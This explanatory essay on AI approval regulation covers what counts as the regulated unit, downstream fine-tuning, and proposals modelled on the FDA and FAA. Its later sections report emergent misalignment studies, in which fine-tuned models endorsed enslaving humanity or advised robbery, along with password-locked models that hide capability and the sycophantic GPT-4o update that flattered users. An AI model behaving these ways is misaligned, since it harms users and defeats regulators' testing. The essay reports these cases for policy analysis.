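# Defining the Regulated Product in AI Regulation

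## What a licence has to identify, and what a deployed AI system consists of

In AI regulation, the regulated product is the thing to which the law attaches a firm's duties, such as running tests, holding a licence and reporting accidents. Drug regulators attach most such duties to a molecule, which stays the same from the laboratory to the pharmacy. AI has no such obvious object. A chatbot combines a trained model with written instructions, documents, ordinary software and filters, and several parties can change parts of this combination after a regulator has tested it. This complicates every proposal to approve AI products before sale, as medicines agencies do with drugs.

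Suppose a regulator has tested and licensed a language model, a program that produces text one fragment at a time, and a company that manages rented flats uses it to build an assistant. The company trains the model further on ten years of its own letters to tenants, writes a page of standing instructions, connects the model to its store of leases and repair records, and gives it an email account to read and send from. It then sells the assistant to other landlords. The company's lawyer would say the licence still covers the whole assistant, because it runs on the licensed model, but a cautious official would say the licence covers none of it, because the tests didn't include the letters, instructions, leases or mailbox.

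### Approval, and what is not approval

Under approval regulation, a firm must test a product, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go on to develop or sell it. This definition follows Carpenter and Ezell (2024), whose paper *An FDA for AI?* considers whether the methods of the US Food and Drug Administration would suit AI. A regime must have both compulsory testing and a regulator's veto to qualify. *Certified Safe*, which proposes approval regulation for the most capable AI, stresses that a firm may need permission to develop a product as well as to market it.

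Other kinds of regulation ask for less, or ask later:

- Registration means that a firm tells the authorities that it and its product exist, and then carries on.
- Disclosure means that the firm publishes information, or hands it to an official, and leaves others to act on it. Test results are the usual example.
- In an audit, an outside examiner compares the product or the firm's conduct with a standard and writes up the findings. Stopping a sale takes a separate decision by somebody with the power to make one.
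- Liability comes after harm. An injured person sues, and a court decides whether the firm pays.

OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* (2026) proposes testing without the veto. The US government's AI testing centre would have to evaluate the most capable models and recommend precautions, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments", according to the wording quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. By the definition above, that is compulsory testing plus disclosure.

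The main argument for requiring approval before sale is that it makes the manufacturer show that a product is safe, as the AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* puts it. Enforcement after the fact leaves the public or an agency to find the harm, often too late to repair it. But approval also makes it more important to identify the product. A court in a liability case can try to reconstruct what caused one past event, whereas a regulator who approves a product is judging copies that nobody has sold yet. That judgment holds only if those copies match what the firm tested in the respects that matter.

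### The regulated unit

The regulated unit is the thing a legal duty or licence attaches to. It can be a molecule, a medical device, an AI model, a whole AI system or a company. A bank can launch a new savings account under its existing licence because the licence covers the company, whereas a drug manufacturer needs a separate approval for each new drug.

What AI regulation should cover is still unsettled. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a debate over whether to regulate models or their uses, and argues that the rules should instead cover large AI developers as companies. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) argues for regulating models together with the systems firms build on them, the organisations that supply those systems, AI agents, and the cloud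 services on which all of these run.

They point out that regulating the model alone assumes its abilities depend mainly on the data and computing used to train it. That computing is usually measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. The total suits a legal threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts and knows it when training ends. It also doesn't change if someone later connects the model to a mailbox.

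### One request, step by step

A landlord's clerk tells an AI assistant that the boiler in flat 12 has failed again and asks it to write to the tenant, saying what the landlord owes her. The clerk sees only the application, which is the program with the text box, buttons and company logo. The application adds other text around the clerk's message before it reaches the model.

The system prompt consists of standing instructions that the developer or the deployer places before the user's input. (The developer is the firm that trained the model. The deployer is the firm that builds it into a product and offers the product to others, here the property company.) This one might limit the assistant to tenancy matters and forbid it to offer more than a month's rent in compensation. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a stack of such instructions in which the model's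 provider sets baseline rules that nobody below may override, the deployer adds its own, and a user's saved preferences rank lowest. The model learns this ranking in training, but training does not guarantee that it will obey. The parties also do not see all of each other's text, so one answer can reflect instructions from people who have never read each other's.

The next part is retrieval, which means fetching documents when a request arrives and adding them to the model's input. The application searches the store for the lease and the repair log of flat 12 and pastes in the relevant passages. The model has them for this request only.

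The computer then passes the assembled text through the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that make up the model itself. It calculates a probability for each possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is, and another can limit how much computing the model does before it answers. Answering a request does not change the weights, but fine-tuning does, because it is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. The property company fine-tuned the model by training it on old letters, so the weights were no longer the ones the regulator had tested.

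Before writing a letter, the model can output a tool call, a formatted line that names a program and its inputs, such as a search of the mailbox for earlier messages from this tenant. The model cannot open the mailbox itself, so software outside it runs the search, adds the result to the input and starts the model again, perhaps many times. This software, which gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts, is called scaffolding. Test reports often call it a harness, and the full title of *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) uses both words for the same layer. The model's input now includes emails from the tenant, who has no part in any of these arrangements.

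A safeguard classifier, which is a separate, smaller model, may check requests, answers, or both, and block or reroute the risky ones. If it blocks one, the clerk sees a refusal. If it reroutes one, a different model writes the reply, and the clerk may not know. Finally, the application shows the draft or sends it.

A configuration is one particular combination of weights, system prompt, retrieval sources, tools, scaffolding and safeguards. If ten landlords each have their own system prompt and can use any one of five document stores and any one of four sets of tools, a single set of weights has 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 possible configurations.

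### Where the model ends

Engineers, companies and lawmakers use "model" and "system" inconsistently. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, and found about twice as many definitions of an AI system as of an AI model. They propose narrow definitions. A model is the trained parameters (the weights) together with the architecture, which specifies exactly how the computer combines them. A system is one or more models, an interface that takes in inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects them. To decide whether a part belongs to the model, they ask whether it is a component of the system and whether it consists of trained parameters.

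The weights count as part of the model, but the system prompt, the temperature setting and the document store do not. Filters and adapters are harder to classify. A filter that works from a list of forbidden words contains no trained parameters, but a safeguard classifier does, so it counts as a separate model or perhaps as part of one. A firm can also fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the original ones, which stay frozen. The original file does not change, but under the definition of Sun and colleagues the model does, because the adapter is trained and works with the original weights as a single unit.

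The names developers give their documentation are a poor guide to whether it covers a model or a whole system. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and has called the equivalent document a "system card" since GPT-4. Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind kept "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, although the document also describes product-level safety filtering.

### Who can change which part

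Who holds a model's weights and who can alter them depends on how the developer releases the model. With open weights, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and alter them. With access through an API (application programming interface), the weights stay on the developer's servers, and customers' software sends requests there. Some developers let API customers fine-tune a copy of the model, which also stays on the developer's servers.

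A downstream modifier is a party other than the original developer that changes a model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses a wider term, "downstream developer", for anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another firm's foundation model (one trained on broad data for many uses). The paper counts scaffolding as a modification and excludes firms that use a model unchanged. The property company is both a deployer and a downstream modifier. Downstream modification seems to be common. When the paper was written, Hugging Face, a site where people share models, reportedly hosted more than 900,000, and many of them seemed to be altered versions of others.

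The times in the table are rough, for a competent small team.

| Layer | What it is | Who can change it | How long a change takes | Could an outsider notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers learned in training | The developer; a deployer, if the developer offers fine-tuning; anyone holding open weights | Months for a new model, hours or days for fine-tuning | Yes, by comparing files, if both versions are public. Behind an API, only from changed behaviour or an announcement |
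| System prompt | Standing instructions ahead of the user's input | The developer and the deployer; the user, for saved preferences; anyone running open weights | Minutes | Seldom. Most providers keep theirs confidential, though some publish them |
| Retrieval sources | Documents that the application fetches for a request | The deployer; a user who uploads files; anyone who can edit a source | Seconds | Only if the answer cites its documents |
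| Tools and scaffolding | Software that runs tool calls, keeps memory and repeats attempts | The developer and the deployer; a user who connects an account; anyone running open weights | Minutes to connect a tool, weeks to build elaborate scaffolding | Partly. The email arrives, but the code behind it stays private |
| Run settings | Temperature, and the computing allowed per answer | The developer and the deployer; sometimes the user; anyone running open weights | Seconds | Hardly, except perhaps through speed or price |
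| Safeguard classifier | A smaller model that blocks or reroutes | The developer, for a model on its own servers; a deployer that adds one; anyone running open weights can leave it out | Minutes to adjust its strictness, days or weeks to retrain it | Partly. Refusals show, the setting behind them does not |
| Application | The interface, and the purpose for which the firm sells it | The deployer | Days to months | Yes, mostly, since customers see it |

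Outsiders can inspect little of a deployed AI system beyond the application and, if the developer has published them, the weights. The components between the weights and the application can change within an hour, and changing them costs little compared with training a model. Goemans and colleagues observe that a good scaffolding method spreads freely once someone has worked it out.

### Three questions for any licence

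A rule that licenses AI products, or attaches any other duty to them, has to answer three questions.

1. What is the unit?
2. What change makes it a new unit?
3. Who answers for the change?

Sun and colleagues similarly say that any AI regulation should specify what it regulates, which actor is responsible and which modifications trigger a duty.

For the landlords' assistant, the unit could be the developer's original weights, the fine-tuned weights, the whole assistant, or the property company. The choice largely determines what counts as new. If the unit is the weights, fine-tuning changes the licensed product, but a new system prompt does not, whatever it says. If the unit is the exact configuration, correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt produces an unlicensed product. Lawmakers usually want a line somewhere between those extremes. A change large enough to require a new assessment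 under a given law is often called a substantial modification. The term has no definite meaning until the law sets a test for "large enough", based on, for example, the computing used, the intended purpose, or the effect on risk.

Responsibility is hard to assign here because the developer and the property company each know only part of what went into the assistant. The developer has not read the letters to tenants or the page of instructions, and if it released open weights it may not know that the company exists. The company does not know how the developer trained the model or what the safety training was meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues doubt that developers can foresee every later modification, and warn that the firms making them may lack the access they need to find the risks. If the assistant promises the tenant of flat 12 a year without rent, the developer can blame the letters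 and the company can blame the model, but each would need the other's records to prove its claim.

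## Carpenter and Ezell on an FDA for AI

In May 2023 Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, told a US Senate hearing that he wanted an "FDA-like regulatory regime for AI", modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, to weigh the risks of large-scale deployments against their benefits. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told senators that his company supported licensing of the kind common in other high-risk industries. That September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for an AI law that would require developers to hold licences. According to *Certified Safe*, developers would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting, and officials could audit companies that applied. In December the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, published *Safe before sale*, which drew lessons from the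 FDA for regulating foundation models.

These proposals would require approval for different things. Marcus spoke of approving deployments, while the senators would license companies that ran the required programmes. *Safe before sale* started with foundation models, but also proposed letting regulators demand evidence from the firms that deploy them. Carpenter and Ezell, both at Harvard, object that comparisons with the FDA have mostly relied on vague metaphors. Carpenter has written a history of the agency's power over drugs, and their 2024 paper examines what that power depends on and whether the same conditions exist in AI. They take no position on whether approval is the best policy even for medicines.

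Carpenter and Ezell explain why compulsory testing and a veto achieve more together than either does alone. A regulator that needs test results for its decision can insist on how firms run the tests. It probably also sets a higher bar than firms would set for themselves, so they test more. A drug company has a further reason to behave well, because the same officials will review its next drug. Most of the cost comes from the experiments rather than the decision, so how often a change sends a product back for testing greatly affects both cost and safety.

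### Why the molecule works as a unit

Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that let drug approval work:

- The regulator can identify the thing it regulates.
- It can identify the firms. Drug development is expensive, and a firm that wants a patent has to put its name to the molecule.
- Tests can measure the risks. Researchers know how to look for liver damage, for example, and how to estimate how often a drug causes it.
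- The regulator can see that a firm is running tests, because funders, clinics and outside statisticians take part in them.
- The regulator can see that a firm is developing or selling a product. Insurers help here, since they pay only for recognised providers and listed products.
- The industry has few enough firms to keep track of, and the medical professions enforce standards of their own.

A molecule satisfies the first condition unusually well. A chemist can establish whether two tablets contain the same compound, and if they do, trial results for patients who took one are evidence about pharmacy customers who take the other. Officials must be able to recognise a good unit of regulation, and evidence about one instance of it must apply to the others.

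The law helps define the product that the FDA regulates. Every drug under study in the United States must have Investigational New Drug status, so the FDA has a record of the molecule before the firm applies to sell it. Another legal category, New Molecular Entity, roughly covers drugs whose active ingredient the agency has not approved before. For medical devices, rules that followed a 1976 statute define Class III, the riskiest and most innovative devices, which need approval before sale. The law also partly defines the responsible firm. The FDA deals with a "sponsor", the company that prepares and submits the application, whether or not that company discovered the molecule.

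A legislature could therefore define a unit for AI, even though AI has no obvious one. It could declare that the licensed product is one particular file of weights, and any official with a copy could check whether another file matched it. But this would not ensure that evidence about one product applied to another, since two firms can put the same file behind different instructions, tools and filters and sell products that behave differently. With drugs, the legal category is based on a substance that already behaves in much the same way from one tablet to the next.

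### How AI departs from the molecule

Approval regulation needs a rule for which products require approval, and Carpenter and Ezell see no clear measure of an AI system's risk on which to base one. Critics have faulted the American and European definitions of risky foundation models both as too broad and as too narrow. Carpenter examines both mistakes in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a solo draft from January 2024 that he marked as preliminary. He argues that if the definition is too broad, inspectors have so many products to review that they miss a dangerous model, and that if it is too narrow, the dangerous model never comes before them.

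Modifications make the regulated product harder to define. Firms and users along the distribution chain can fine-tune a system or place it in new scaffolding, either of which can change its risk. Carpenter and Ezell mention research on training methods that make a model hard to modify for bad purposes, but leave open how much these could help. If the methods worked well, the approved weights would be a little more like a drug molecule, but firms and users could still change the scaffolding.

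The reverse problem arises when a developer trains a new model with the same architecture and much the same data as an approved one. Carpenter and Ezell note that a regulator might not count it as new. Exempting it would save an expensive round of tests. But two training runs on the same data normally produce different weights, so the exemption would depend on the two models behaving alike, which someone would have to test.

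A diagram in the paper shows five situations a regulator may face. In the best, it sees the lab and every test. It may instead see only some of the tests, see all of them when they miss dangerous behaviour, or never learn that the lab and its models exist. In the remaining situation, it has full information about the original model and makes its decision about that model, but never sees the modified version.

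Customers can end up using a model the regulator never reviewed, even if nobody cheats. Suppose a lab submits a model with honest test results, and the regulator rightly approves it. Someone then fine-tunes a copy and supplies it to customers without applying for approval, either because the law doesn't treat the copy as a new product or because they don't know that it does. The regulator's file still describes the original accurately, but not the copy customers are using. The regulator needs a rule that requires people who modify a model to come forward, or some way to detect the copies, because better tests of the original would not fix the problem.

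Drug regulators can mostly ignore products that never reach the market, because a failed drug goes unused. An unreleased AI model is a greater worry, because someone could steal its weights and have a working model, and another lab may develop a similar one. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a firm should need approval for a large training run, for some kinds of modification after it, or for operating a large data centre that trains and stores regulated models. A planned training run is easy to identify by its size, date and place, but regulators would have no test results because the model doesn't exist yet.

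Deployers may choose a product's guardrails and decide how to monitor its use, so a regulator might want to approve their actions as well as, or instead of, the developer's. But deployers generally have less expertise and money than developers and, perhaps most importantly for Carpenter and Ezell, cannot see developers' proprietary information about the system. Medicine addresses the same difficulty with trained prescribers, who stand between an approved drug and its use and whom courts can hold liable for mistakes. AI has nobody with comparable training or duties between a licensed model and, for example, a clerk who asks it what to offer a tenant.

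### Evidence that cannot be pooled

The FDA can pool the experiences of thousands of patients who take one molecule or receive one design of hip implant. Carpenter and Ezell stress that this works only if the products and the experiences are alike enough to count as the same thing. They give no figures, so the following numbers are invented to illustrate how much a regulator loses when versions differ.

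Suppose testers run a product n times, with independent runs, and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance is 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives roughly p = 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. So 3,000 trials of one product without a failure put the upper bound at about 0.1%.

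If the product comes in ten versions and nobody can show that a result for one holds for another, the same 3,000 trials give each version only 300. The upper bound for each version then rises to 1%, even with no failures. The 200 configurations of the landlords' assistant would get 15 trials each.

| Versions that testers cannot pool | Clean trials of each, from 3,000 in all | 95% upper bound on each version's failure rate | Total trials needed to reach 0.1% for every version |
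|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 10 | 300 | 1% | 30,000 |
| 200 | 15 | about 18% | 600,000 |

The illustration is harsh in assuming that a test of one version tells you nothing about the next. Versions that share weights have a lot in common, and statisticians have methods for partially pooling evidence across them. Carpenter concedes this in the draft, but warns that as the differences between versions become more complicated, a regulator can put less trust in assumptions that hold for large uniform samples.

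An AI lab can automate 600,000 test runs, whereas no drug company could recruit 600,000 patients to try out the variants of a pill. But the formula assumes independent trials drawn from the conditions of real use, and 600,000 prompts from one automatic generator may repeat the same few situations.

The problem recurs after release. If one landlord's assistant sends a tenant someone else's repair records, the regulator has to work out whether the fault lies in the model's weights, and so affects every landlord who uses the model, or in how that landlord connected the document store. When several hospitals report the same side effect from a drug, their reports at least concern the same molecule.

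Carpenter's draft considers an objection to this whole line of argument, which is that AI testing often resembles the stress tests financial regulators run on banks. These tests check whether a bank would survive a particular disaster, rather than counting its failures over a thousand ordinary days. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to make it misbehave, works similarly, and one successful attack is informative without a large sample. Carpenter replies that no financial regulator he knows of makes a stress test a condition for releasing a product, so someone would have to specify how the results determine approval. The 2024 paper adds that tests of this kind favour dangers people have already imagined. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

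The objection is right about finding faults but not about showing that there are none. A successful attack proves that the tested version has a weakness. If every attack fails, the testers have another record with no faults, and they still have to decide which other versions it covers.

### How much weight the authors put on the unit

In January 2024, Carpenter made product definition the first of his pitfalls, and two cases worried him. The first was low-rank adaptation, the usual way to train an adapter, which lets people make meaningful changes to a large model cheaply and leaves it unclear which adaptations would count as products. The second was that foundation models might generate further foundation models. If each of these deserved its own review, the number of products could explode. The later paper leaves out the second case in its discussion of units and broadens the first to cover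 scaffolding and every party in the distribution chain.

The definition of approval regulation also changed. In the draft, a firm experiments on a new product before marketing it, and the regulator decides whether the firm may market it. In the paper, the testing comes before "subsequent activities", of which release is only one example. This wider wording allows an approval requirement before a training run or a modification, so the regulated unit need not be a product for sale.

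The draft offers a possible solution that the joint paper does not develop. Regulators could standardise the tests for a standard set of foundation models, which would leave them to adapt the tests to new variants and detect risks that emerge later. This would make comparison easier, but regulators would still have to decide which variants are different enough to need an adapted test, and that is very close to deciding which changes make a new product.

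Carpenter and Ezell write that none of their argument should be read as an impossibility result, and that the conditions for approval could arise later through policy or changes in the industry. Their abstract lists the difficulty of defining the product first among the poor fits, but their conclusion does not include it in the two "greatest impediments". Those are enforcing testing rules and limits on development and deployment, and, "perhaps most important", the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Approval regulation developed around large samples and well-defined harms, which AI evaluation doesn't yet have.

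Drug regulation gives some support for prioritizing enforcement over definition. The molecule is about as clear a unit as a regulator could want, yet firms still neglect their obligations. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. A clear unit lets a regulator identify who has broken a rule, but the regulator still has to enforce it.

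To assess the second impediment, suppose a law froze an AI product completely, with the same weights, instructions, tools and filters for every customer. Testers could then pool all their trials and soon have a good estimate of how often the product misquotes a lease. They would still have no failure rate for a catastrophe that has never happened and that no test reproduces. So the ranking seems right for the catastrophic risks that the paper mainly concerns. For everyday harms, which testers can count, the changing product may well be the bigger obstacle.

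Carpenter and Ezell propose a gradual approach, in which governments learn from the lighter rules they already have, such as registration and reporting, before building anything like the FDA. They hope governments will learn, among other things, how to define a regulated system, since registration also requires a definition. A bad definition does less harm in a register, where it produces a poor list, than in an approval rule, where it blocks a harmless product or lets a dangerous one through. They acknowledge that going slowly has a weakness, because there may be no second attempt if the worst risks materialise early.

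### The reply in *Certified Safe*

*Certified Safe*, also from 2024, cites Carpenter and Ezell and accepts several of their worries, but is more hopeful. It sets out a complete scheme, which it models on the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would oversee any model whose developer planned to use more than 10^26 FLOP in training. There would be five phases, with an official decision at the end of each of the first four:

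1. In the planning phase, the developer reports how much computing it expects to use.
2. Before training starts, it submits the design, a timetable, its security measures and a forecast of what the model will be able to do at various points. The regulator then grants or refuses permission to train.
3. During training, officials compare the model's progress with the forecast and can order a pause. The two sides also agree on a list of safety requirements and on tests for each one.
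4. After training, the developer runs the tests, and the regulator checks them and repeats a sample. If it is satisfied, it issues a deployment card that states where and how the firm may release the model.
5. After release, the developer reports incidents, repeats evaluations periodically and accepts inspections.

The first argument for the scheme is that its checkpoints fit the way developers already work, since they design, train, test and release models in that order. A gate before training also leaves officials with no model to judge, and the forecasts partly make up for that.

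This is convincing for the part of the process that the original developer controls. A training run above the threshold takes months and uses so much computing power that it is hard to hide. The breaks disappear once other firms have the model. When the property company fine-tunes it on old letters and then rewrites the instructions, the company doesn't go through any of the five phases. The proposal expressly covers only the model itself, not the systems and applications that others derive from it.

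That choice also produces one of the proposal's claimed advantages, a small number of models to review. Carpenter feared that there would be more variants than the regulator could handle, and *Certified Safe* avoids this problem largely by leaving the variants out. Its table of thirteen challenges has no separate entry for changes that downstream firms make.

The scheme's testing rules contain a partial answer. Testers should try to draw out the model's worst behaviour using any method available in the planned deployment. If customers can fine-tune the model through an API, testers should consider fine-tuning it too, and should take account of the scaffolding in use at the time. The regulator would in effect approve the model together with a range of things others may do to it. The property company could then train the model on its letters without a new application, as long as the earlier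 tests had covered that sort of training.

This seems the most promising idea in the reply, and it partly answers the objection about units. How well it works depends on how tightly the developer can limit others' changes to the model. Developers can block certain kinds of fine-tuning when they offer a model through an API, but they have no such control once they release the weights, so for open models the tests would have to cover every change anyone might make.

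The range also goes out of date. *Certified Safe* gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets a model to write out its reasoning step by step. This improved all sufficiently capable models at once without changing their weights, and forecasts of what models could do had to be revised. The proposal's remedy is to repeat the evaluations after release with the strongest techniques then available. That would catch a general advance like this one, at least for models the developer still controls, but it would be less likely to catch something one deployer had built in private.

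The proposal treats the developer's own changes to a model more strictly before release than after. If the developer fine-tunes the model during the testing phase, it must repeat a large, representative sample of the tests already run. If it fine-tunes the model after release to correct a fault, it notifies the regulator, and some evaluations may follow while customers continue to use the model. This difference makes practical sense because repairs to known weaknesses shouldn't be delayed. But after several repairs, the product on sale differs somewhat from the one the regulator examined, and the proposal sets no point at which the changes add up to a new model.

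A firm could obtain approval for one model and deploy another, possibly a derivative of the first. *Certified Safe* rates this danger "deep", its most serious grade, and compares it to Volkswagen fitting 11 million vehicles with software that lowered emissions in laboratory tests but not on the road. Researchers have shown that a model can similarly imitate a weaker one until it receives a password. Possible countermeasures include identification numbers for models and hardware checks on how a firm trained them. These would help a regulator recognise the approved weights, but would do less to show whether a deployer had changed the instructions and filters around them.

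The second argument uses the difficulty Carpenter and Ezell raise as a reason for recall power. *Certified Safe* argues that the regulator needs the power to order a recall because models change and reveal new behaviour after release, just as the FAA had the power to ground Boeing 737-9 MAX aircraft in 2024. It adds that a regulator with this power would in effect control release too, and so would be an approval regulator even if it were not called one.

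The history of the FDA counts against that last step. As Carpenter and Ezell point out, the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the federal government inspect and remove drugs already on sale, but not block therapeutic drugs before sale. Congress did not require review before marketing until the 1930s, after a disaster that *Certified Safe* describes in its introduction. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company shipped 633 crates of Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine that contained a poison used as antifreeze, after checking little more than its flavour, appearance and smell. The FDA had no power to stop the first sale. It sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the drug, and more than 100 people had died by the time they finished.

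Models change after release, which is a good reason to want a regulator that can act after release. But the regulator might not learn of a change, and approval beforehand might not have covered it. A recall also requires something to collect and someone to collect it from. The inspectors of 1937 were looking for bottles, and they recovered the 234 gallons that remained. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone may have a copy, and the developer has no list of who does.

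## Changes to the weights after release: fine-tuning and developer updates

Untraceable copies matter to a regulator mainly because altered weights can behave differently from the originals. Outsiders fine-tune models for their own purposes, and developers train their models further and supply the result under the old name. Both practices have changed models in ways that the people making the changes did not expect.

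### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. *Nature* published the journal version in January 2026. According to the Japanese summary on Nature Asia, the publisher's regional site, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, which the original rarely did. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original. In some answers it said that AI should enslave humanity, and in others it gave violent advice. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. Nature Asia also names Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct as an affected model.

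*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that, in control conditions, fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the training data presented as educational. So the flawed code was not enough on its own. It seems to have mattered whether the model was secretly adding a vulnerability to the work of someone who had asked for help, or supplying an insecure example to someone who wanted one. An inspector who looked only at the code in a company's training file could easily miss that difference.

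The 20% figure comes from selected questions, so it does not measure the share of bad answers that an ordinary customer would see. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) tested general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, using matched harmless data for comparison, and found misalignment that was infrequent but broad in content. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), any single rate depends on the judge (usually another language model), the cut-off and the choice of questions, and a low rate can hide large shifts in particular behaviours. A regulator who set one maximum rate for fine-tuned models could therefore pass some that had changed considerably.

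The effect also occurs with training data other than code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it at OpenAI and then built new data sets on health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. Each subject had 6,000 questions, with separate sets of correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Every wrong set made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and no correct set did. A model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder for a person checking the data to spot.

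The property company trained its assistant on ten years of letters to tenants. Suppose that many of those letters misstated what the landlord owed for repairs. In the health data, misalignment appeared once a quarter of the answers were subtly wrong, whereas the code data needed about three quarters. But a language model generated those answers for the experiment. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary human writing, broad misalignment appeared only if the resulting model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. A real archive of letters is therefore probably less dangerous than the synthetic sets, though the company would have little reason to check for broad misalignment, since it would test the assistant only on subjects such as leases and boilers.

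### What causes it, and whether repairs last

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into many signals, some of which researchers can match to a theme. They compared the signals before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers. One signal that grew stronger responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". The original GPT-4o gave malicious answers when they strengthened this signal, and the misaligned versions gave fewer such answers when they weakened it.

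Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. A villain is more likely than a conscientious assistant to give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens the villain, along with the villain's other habits. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar signals in four open-weight models and could raise misalignment to as much as 62% by strengthening one signal. They then looked for the source of the signals in a million web documents from an open training collection, and retrieved recurring stories about villains and domination.

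On this account, the tendency was already in the original weights and fine-tuning brought it out. That supports the idea in *Certified Safe* that testers should try fine-tuning a model before release if customers will be able to do so. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) challenges the account. It also induced misalignment with narrow training, but found that the effect was very sensitive to minor features of the data and found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), by contrast, cites several earlier studies that converged on much the same internal direction in separately trained models.

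Misalignment caused by fine-tuning at first looked easy to repair. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o version trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on about 120 examples of secure code, which cut its misalignment score to 0.1%. Fine-tuning it instead on correct health advice, an unrelated field, cut the score to 0.5%. If this worked generally, a regulator could require brief corrective training after any fine-tuning and not worry much about what came before.

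Later work makes that less attractive. *An Emergent Mirage* also saw almost immediate repair, but traced most of it to a difference in the length of the answers in the training sets. Once the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three common remedies:

- mixing harmless examples into the bad data;
- training the model afterwards on helpful, honest and harmless answers;
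- inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training examples that accounts for the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to adopt it as a general habit.

All three lowered the rate of misalignment on standard questions, but it could return when a prompt resembled the original bad data. A repaired model could therefore pass a regulator's general test and still misbehave in the kind of work the company trained it to do.

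The internal signals may give earlier warning. In Wang and colleagues' mixed data sets, the toxic persona signal rose when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. But an examiner needs access to the weights to measure this signal, and the property company would not have that access for a model on the developer's servers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

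OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024. By May 2025 it had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each involved new post-training, which follows the long initial training run and shapes how a model answers people. So within a year, users had dealt with several different sets of weights under the name "GPT-4o".

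In April 2025 an OpenAI update made ChatGPT sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

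OpenAI gave its first explanation within days, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which says that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback from users. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called this account "relatively thin" but welcomed OpenAI's second one, which he compared to the report engineers write after an outage.

The second account describes the training. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to prompts, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

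The update generally did well in automated evaluations, including those of behaviour. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare the results, people seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. None of the tests that informed the launch decision measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

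Under an approval regime, a regulator with the same tests would probably have approved the update. It might have given more weight to the testers' unease, since it has no product to ship, but only if the rules let it refuse approval on that basis. OpenAI has since said that it will treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, and it has added sycophancy tests to its process.

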